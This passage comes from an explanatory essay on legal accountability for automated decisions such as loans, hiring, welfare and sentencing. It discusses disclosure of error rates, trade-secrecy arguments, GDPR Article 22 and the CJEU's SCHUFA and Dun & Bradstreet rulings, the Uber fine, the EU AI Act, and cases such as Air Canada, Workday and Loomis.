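In practice, institutions often don't know their error rates. To estimate its wrongful refusals, the lender above would have to lend to a random sample of the 278 people it refused. If it approved 100 of them, it would expect about 65 to repay. Cofone and Strandburg argue that an institution that can't produce even an estimate has failed a minimum standard, and that a regulator might reasonably stop it from using the system. Until an institution has an estimate, it can at least publish how many people in each group it accepts and refuses.

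This answer is rather strict for a small charity that uses a simple program to sort applications, but it seems fair for a bank. The requirement would also create information that doesn't exist now, though it would not help much with an individual complaint.

### Reasons for secrecy

Institutions usually defend secrecy by saying that disclosure would let people game the system, reveal trade secrets or violate privacy. Each can be a good reason to withhold some information, but institutions tend to use them to withhold nearly everything. New York City, for example, has not told parents the details of how its school admissions lottery works. Officials cite trade secrets and the risk that parents would game the system, although families can't change a random number.

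Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold:

1. The system relies on a fact that is only loosely connected to what it should measure.
2. People can change that fact.
3. Changing it costs them little enough to be worth it.
4. Changing it doesn't make them any more deserving of a good decision.

Suppose the lender's network marks people down for writing their names in capital letters, because such people have repaid less often. An applicant who learned this could easily switch to small letters and would be no more likely to repay. All four conditions hold, so the lender has a reason to keep this detail from applicants. Missed payments don't meet the fourth condition, so the lender has no such reason to hide their role. No one can game the choice of training data or the system's goal either.

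An accurate system is usually hard to game. Cofone and Strandburg compare two rules that a charity might use to find committed staff, one requiring applicants to have volunteered ten hours a week for five years and the other requiring ten hours in total. Few people would meet the first requirement just to get a job there, but many would meet the second. The second rule is easy to game because it was a poor test of commitment to begin with. One exception is a hideout that only members of a gang use. Going there is excellent evidence of membership until the members learn that the police are watching and move somewhere else.

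An institution's behaviour can also reveal whether it really fears gaming. If a lender already accepts many people who default, it evidently doesn't much mind letting bad applicants through, and it is suspicious if the lender suddenly worries about them when somebody asks for disclosure.

Defenders of trade secrecy argue that companies will not invest in better systems if rivals can copy them. This argument has some force for an accurate commercial system that was expensive to build, but very little for one that performs badly. It also has very little force for a system that a government built or paid a company to design, because the public has already covered the cost.

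Even for commercial systems, secrecy may last too long. A manufacturer's trade secrets often come to an end because rivals can normally buy its product, take it apart and work out how it is made. Outsiders can't do this with a bank's lending model, because it isn't for sale, they see only scattered decisions, and only the bank has the loan records used to build it. Cofone and Strandburg add that markets reward good products only when buyers can judge quality. Since the public can't judge a secret system, secrecy may encourage companies to invest in the wrong improvements.

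Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, worries that trade secrecy harms civil rights. Courts have often refused to let defendants see the source code of software that produced evidence against them. People may not even know they have grounds for a complaint. When the American Civil Liberties Union challenged job advertisements on Facebook that employers showed only to men, it had trouble finding plaintiffs, because women couldn't know which advertisements they had not seen. Katyal doubts that legislators will act soon and wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, who already know what the company is hiding. Such protection could expose serious wrongdoing, but only if an employee notices the problem and is willing to risk her career.

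Privacy is a good reason not to publish a bank's loan records, which contain details of other people's lives, but it doesn't justify withholding a summary of who is in the data. It is an even weaker reason to keep our applicant from seeing her own file.

De Laat (2018), in *Algorithmic decision-making based on machine learning from big data*, opposes full transparency towards the public because of these objections. He concludes that, for now, only oversight bodies should get complete access. He also wants decisions to become easier to understand, either by explaining them afterwards or by using models that people can read from the start.

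Limiting disclosure to inspectors is sensible for source code, weights and personal records, because inspectors can examine these without revealing them to fraudsters or competitors. Limiting all disclosure this way would give the public too little information. An oversight body may lack staff or expertise, or become too friendly with the companies it inspects. If error rates are public, a journalist can at least ask why the inspectors have done nothing. Cofone and Strandburg treat disclosure to the public as the ideal and would limit it to overseers only where publication would seriously increase gaming or discourage innovation. They recognise that every intermediary creates a new principal-agent problem, so they would consider, for example, who funds the auditors.

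Cofone and Strandburg also suggest disclosing information in stages. A bank might first publish its aims, error rates and data sources. If these raised suspicions that the bank couldn't answer, an auditor would examine the model under a duty of confidentiality, and a court could later order wider disclosure. They concede that secrecy is sometimes best, because making a system both accurate and impossible to game may be too difficult or expensive.

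### Two disputes over who made the decision

Institutions have begun to argue before courts and tribunals that an automated decision was not theirs. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. When Air Canada refused the refund, he took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

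In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Nobody had to explain how the chatbot had produced the false answer. The ruling counts against Matthias's claim that unpredictable outputs leave nobody liable, although one small case doesn't settle what happens when the harm is larger or harder to prove.

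The dispute between Derek Mobley and Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen job applicants, is harder. Montgomery reports that Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and was rejected every time. Workday's defence is that its software only evaluates qualifications and that employers make the decisions. This places responsibility on the humans who use the software, whereas Air Canada had tried to place it on the software itself.

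In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed Mobley to pursue the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because the employers had allegedly handed part of their hiring to its tools. On 22 June 2026, according to Montgomery, the same judge let further claims go ahead under California civil rights law and the Americans with Disabilities Act, including one that the software used gaps in people's work history as a proxy for disability. The rulings mean only that Workday has to answer the claims, and the judge has not found that it discriminated against anyone.

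Montgomery thinks the early rulings suggest that both the vendor and the employer may have to answer for a discriminatory result. That would be a good outcome, because Workday knows how it built and tested the software, while each employer knows how it configured the software and what its staff did with the results. If only employers were liable, Workday would have less reason to look for a fault that affects all its customers. An employer that wasn't liable could ignore signs that its own settings were excluding people with disabilities.

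Opacity matters more in Mobley's case than in Moffatt's. Moffatt could show the tribunal what the chatbot had written and compare it with the airline's policy. Mobley has a long list of rejections, which might have many causes. To prove his claim about gaps in work history, he will probably need records from Workday or the employers showing how applicants with such gaps fared compared with similar applicants without them.

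## What courts and laws now require

Mobley had to sue to have any prospect of seeing Workday's records. Some laws give people information about a decision, or a human to complain to, without a lawsuit. France passed one of the first in 1978. It forbade judges to base any ruling that assesses a person's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision of this kind. The law also gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

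The French law therefore combined the view that people are owed reasons with the view that a human must make the final judgment, and it was stricter with courts than with banks. In 2018 France also came close to the view that only readable models should decide about people. Its Constitutional Council, reviewing a law that let public bodies make some decisions about individuals entirely by algorithm, held that the body must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the program handled her case. It also barred public bodies from relying solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the body's control and approval. The lender's network would meet the second requirement if its weights stayed fixed after training, but a public body that used it would probably fail the first.

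### A right to a human, and perhaps to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to public bodies and companies in every EU member state since May 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly serious way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

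Three exceptions allow an organisation to automate the decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include its own suitable safeguards.

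Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask for the data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it was not, and that people could at most demand a general description of how a system works. The only explicit mention of an explanation of a particular decision is in the preamble, which isn't binding, and Article 22's list of safeguards leaves it out. Later that year Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision.

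On the narrower reading, the bank would only have to tell our applicant that its network considers income, missed payments and years at an address. On the wider reading, it would have to tell her something about why it refused her.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if a loan officer reviews every estimate, the bank can say that neither Article 22 nor the duty to explain the logic applies. This could leave our applicant worse off, because she would lose her clearest legal claim to an explanation in exchange for a four-minute review that might not help her.

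### When a score is already the decision

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, dealt with part of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which lawyers usually call SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her credit score and described its methods in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which facts it had used or how much weight each had. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

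A court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself count as an automated decision. The CJEU held that it does if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody has objected. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the Wiesbaden court to settle whether German law provided one.

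The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between two companies, but its reach depends on how lenders use the scores. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, points out that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how strongly lenders draw on them. Suppose an agency sells the same score to two banks. Of every 100 applicants with low scores, one bank refuses 98, while the other interviews them all and approves 30. The score is very probably a decision about the first bank's applicants but may not be one about the second bank's, although the agency calculated it the same way for both. The CJEU set no threshold for how strongly a lender must draw on a score, and the agency may not know how its customers use it.

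The reasoning also seems to apply to a bank that runs its own network and has an employee sign off on whatever the network recommends. The CJEU didn't have to decide that case. But it would be odd if an estimate that settles the outcome counted as a decision when an outside agency produced it but not when the bank did.

### What a company has to explain

The dispute over explanations reached the CJEU in a case about a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. The operator turned a customer down because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company had told her only that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it said that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her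 more.

The information she received even suggested that her credit was very good. A court in Vienna therefore wanted to know how much the company had to disclose, and whether she must be able to check what it disclosed. The court's expert thought she needed the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check that it had applied the same rule.

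In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision was made and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data, concisely and clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. The complexity of the calculations does not excuse the company from explaining them.

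The CJEU said the right to an explanation exists mainly so that people can give their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. This is close to Vredenburgh's view that people need explanations to defend their interests. The CJEU went further by requiring the company to explain the person's own result, whereas Vredenburgh would often accept a general account of the rules.

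The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data about her would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation of the kind Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017. For our applicant, the bank could say that the network would have given her 0.84 without the missed payment. But it could mention only her income, which wouldn't alert her to the false record. The CJEU partly addressed this by noting that people have a separate right to see the data about them and check that it is correct. Our applicant should therefore ask for her file as well as an explanation.

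The words "actually applied" are probably the most important in the judgment. They make it risky for a bank to send out whichever factors LIME or SHAP ranks highest. The CJEU didn't forbid black boxes or say what should happen if nobody can give a faithful explanation, but a bank that can't explain a refusal will find it hard to comply.

The CJEU held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see, so neither disclosure nor secrecy is automatic. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores the expert wanted. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access that would reveal a business secret, but the CJEU held that a member state can't fix the result in advance. This procedure resembles the staged disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg recommend.

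### A fine of €825 million

The largest penalty so far for breaking Article 22 of the GDPR concerns automated decisions about work. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions*, reports that only one GDPR fine, against Meta, has been larger. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (Mills & Reeve, 2026) puts the fine at almost 2 percent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025.

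The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority took it on because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers who were flagged for suspected fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. Drivers could earn nothing through Uber while their accounts were deactivated, and the deactivation could become permanent if their ratings stayed low. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority based its finding on the complete absence of human intervention. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

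Uber disputes this. In a reply carried by Euronext, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never permanently deactivated those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. By 8 October 2026, when the EDPB, the board that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, published the notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber had stopped the practices and appealed, but no court had given a final ruling.

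If the findings survive the appeal, the case will show that ignoring Article 22 can be expensive. It won't settle how much human involvement is enough, because the authority found none. If Uber had paid someone to approve each deactivation after a glance at the rating, the authority would have had to decide whether that person made any difference. According to a comment on the case in the National Law Review, routine approval of a system's recommendation is unlikely to be sufficient, and the reviewer should have enough information, authority and ability to depart from it. Advocates of a human final judge ask for much the same things.

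### Proposals to weaken Article 22

While the Dutch authority was working on this case, the European Commission proposed changing the rule. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments published in November 2025, would have turned Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which they are allowed. It would also have made clear that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. That change would make the contract exception easier for a bank to satisfy, because a human can nearly always decide about a loan.

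The EDPB and the EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for EU institutions, said these changes needed clarifying to be meaningful and legally sound. They wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. In March 2026, the campaign group EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* that an early compromise among member states seemed to have dropped the change to Article 22.

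The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the whole package on 21 October. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) lists a rule in the package that would let organisations treat a data access request as excessive if they can show "an abusive intention". This could affect explanations too, since people use access requests to find out how a company judged them. According to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position, and the two still had to negotiate a final text. Article 22 therefore remained unchanged in late 2026, but its future wording was undecided.

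The United Kingdom has already relaxed its version. Mills and Reeve explain that since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a company can justify many automated decisions by its own legitimate interests. It must then tell people about the decisions and give them a way to contest them, including human review. For our applicant, the difference from EU law may be small, because a European bank that relies on the contract exception owes her much the same safeguards. The change matters more for companies that couldn't use any of the three European exceptions. Mills and Reeve add that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal in Britain.

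### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems themselves. Its strictest duties apply to uses it classifies as high-risk. An annex lists many of these, including checking creditworthiness, screening job applicants, deciding on welfare benefits and helping judges. The Act calls an organisation that uses a system a "deployer", so a bank that buys a neural network to check creditworthiness is a deployer, and the company that sold it the network is the provider.

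| Provision | What it requires | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and supply instructions that cover its limits | The bank learns that the network does badly with self-employed people |
| Article 14 | People must be able to oversee the system, which includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias and overriding its output | The loan officer can see why 0.74 might be wrong and reject it |
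| Article 15 | The system must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and the instructions must state how accurate it is | The provider reports the network's error rate |
| Article 86 | A person seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Our applicant learns what part the estimate played in her refusal |

Article 14 reflects the view that a human must make the final judgment, Article 15 the view that proven reliability is enough, and Article 86 the view that people are owed reasons. Article 13 supports the human overseer, since it requires transparency to the bank, not to our applicant. No article requires a lender to use a readable model, even when an equally accurate one is available. A provider can try to meet Article 13 with a black box that comes with good instructions and some tools for interpreting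 its outputs.

Article 86 also closes part of the gap left by the word "solely" in the GDPR. It applies to decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a person signs them, so the bank can't avoid it by having a loan officer sign off. But it requires less than the CJEU does. The "main elements of the decision" might mean the missed payment and its effect on the estimate, or only that the estimate fell short of 0.80. Courts have not yet decided which meaning applies.

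Most of these requirements don't apply yet. The duties for the listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The postponement covers Articles 13 to 15. Article 86 is in a different chapter, but it depends on the same list of high-risk systems, so people probably can't rely on it much sooner. A system that a private lender already uses when the duties start will mostly be exempt until someone significantly changes its design.

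The weakest point of Article 14 of the EU AI Act is that it concerns only what overseers are able to do. A provider must design the system so that a competent person could notice and override a mistake, and a deployer must choose people with the training and authority to do it. Neither has to show that these people catch more mistakes than they add, and experiments on human review suggest that many won't.

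### Two American cases

American law has no general equivalent of Article 22, so people have mostly relied on the constitutional right to due process, which requires the government to use fair procedures. *State v. Loomis* tested this right in criminal sentencing. In 2013 police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because its calculation was a trade secret, and that he was being judged by the behaviour of a group.

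The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's appeal in 2016. It said that he could check the answers and public records that went into his risk score, even though he couldn't see how COMPAS, the program that produced it, weighed them. The court also barred judges from using a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain a score must warn the judge that its method is secret, that it rests on data about groups, and that studies have raised concerns about how it classifies minority offenders.

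The court relied on the judge as a safeguard, which Green criticises as circular. The warnings are also weak because a judge learns from them that the score might be wrong, but not how to tell whether it is wrong about Loomis. A careful judge therefore doesn't know whether to discount the score a little or ignore it.

Teachers in Houston had more success in court. Their school district rated them with software from the company SAS, which compared pupils' test results with the results it predicted for them. The district used low ratings as a ground for dismissal. SAS kept the method secret, and the teachers' expert couldn't reproduce the scores with the limited access he had. The district wouldn't readily correct an individual teacher's score, because a new calculation could change every other teacher's rating.

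In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers take their due process claim to trial, because they had no meaningful way to check that their ratings were right. He didn't order SAS to reveal its method. He reasoned that if a public employer can't reconcile a secret algorithm with fair procedure, it should give up the policy and the company can keep its secret. He also rejected the teachers' separate claim that the ratings were too irrational to use at all. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

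The two rulings can be reconciled because a judge in Wisconsin was still supposed to make the decision, while in Houston the rating could largely determine whether a teacher lost her job. But this distinction depends heavily on whether the sentencing judge really is independent of the score. Neither Loomis nor the teachers could check how their scores were calculated.

### Welfare in South Africa and courts in India

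A South African case shows how much a court can do without discussing how a program works. During the pandemic the government created a small monthly grant, later 370 rand, for adults with almost no income, who had to apply online. Software compared each application with government databases and bank records, and rejected anyone who had received more than 624 rand in a month, even if the money was a loan or a gift from a relative. Applicants could appeal but could not submit new evidence.

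In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled for two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants. It found the online-only process, the broad definition of income and the ban on new evidence in appeals unlawful. The government sought to appeal. None of the rules was hard to understand, so an explanation would have told a refused applicant exactly why she got nothing, but she still couldn't have done anything about it. She needed to show somebody that the money was a loan, the kind of evidence Freiesleben and colleagues think should count most.

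In July 2025 the High Court of Kerala, in India, went further towards requiring human judgment by telling the judges and staff of the state's lower courts not to use AI tools to reach findings, orders or judgments. They may use approved tools for limited tasks, under human supervision and with a record of each use. This is close to Weizenbaum's position, and it suits courts better than banks because a judge cannot delegate her authority to decide.

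### Complying without helping anyone

Many of these duties are easy to satisfy on paper. A bank can send our applicant a paragraph listing the kinds of data its network uses, and have an officer click "approve" on each refusal. The bank will then have records of an explanation and a review, but neither gave her a chance to show that the missed payment wasn't hers. Babic and Cohen fear that laws requiring explanations will lead to this result, and Green has the same fear about laws requiring oversight.

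Similarly, Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer in the Austrian case an account of its method that contradicted the result. A federal court ruled in October 2019 that the company had told her too little, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided the company had done enough, even though it had told her nothing more. The CJEU's judgment came more than five years after the ruling, and few people would persist that long over a contract worth €10 a month.

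Defenders of the rules can reply that a vague duty often becomes stricter once somebody enforces it. The duty to provide "meaningful information" sounded weak in 2017, but by 2025 it required a company to explain what it had actually done. Although SCHUFA said it made no decisions, the CJEU looked at what banks did with its scores. Even a poor explanation can be useful evidence; for example, a contradiction in Dun & Bradstreet's account helped persuade the court in Vienna that something was wrong.

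This reply is convincing about what the law says, but less so about whether people can use it. The drivers who complained about Uber had an association's support, and they still waited six years for a decision that Uber has appealed. Our applicant would be on her own, with a smaller loss. A legal right to an explanation will help her mainly if she can hand the matter to a regulator or a consumer group, and if they ask the bank for more than its paperwork. They could ask how often its officers overturn a refusal, how many of those changes turn out to be right, and what happens when an applicant reports a false record.
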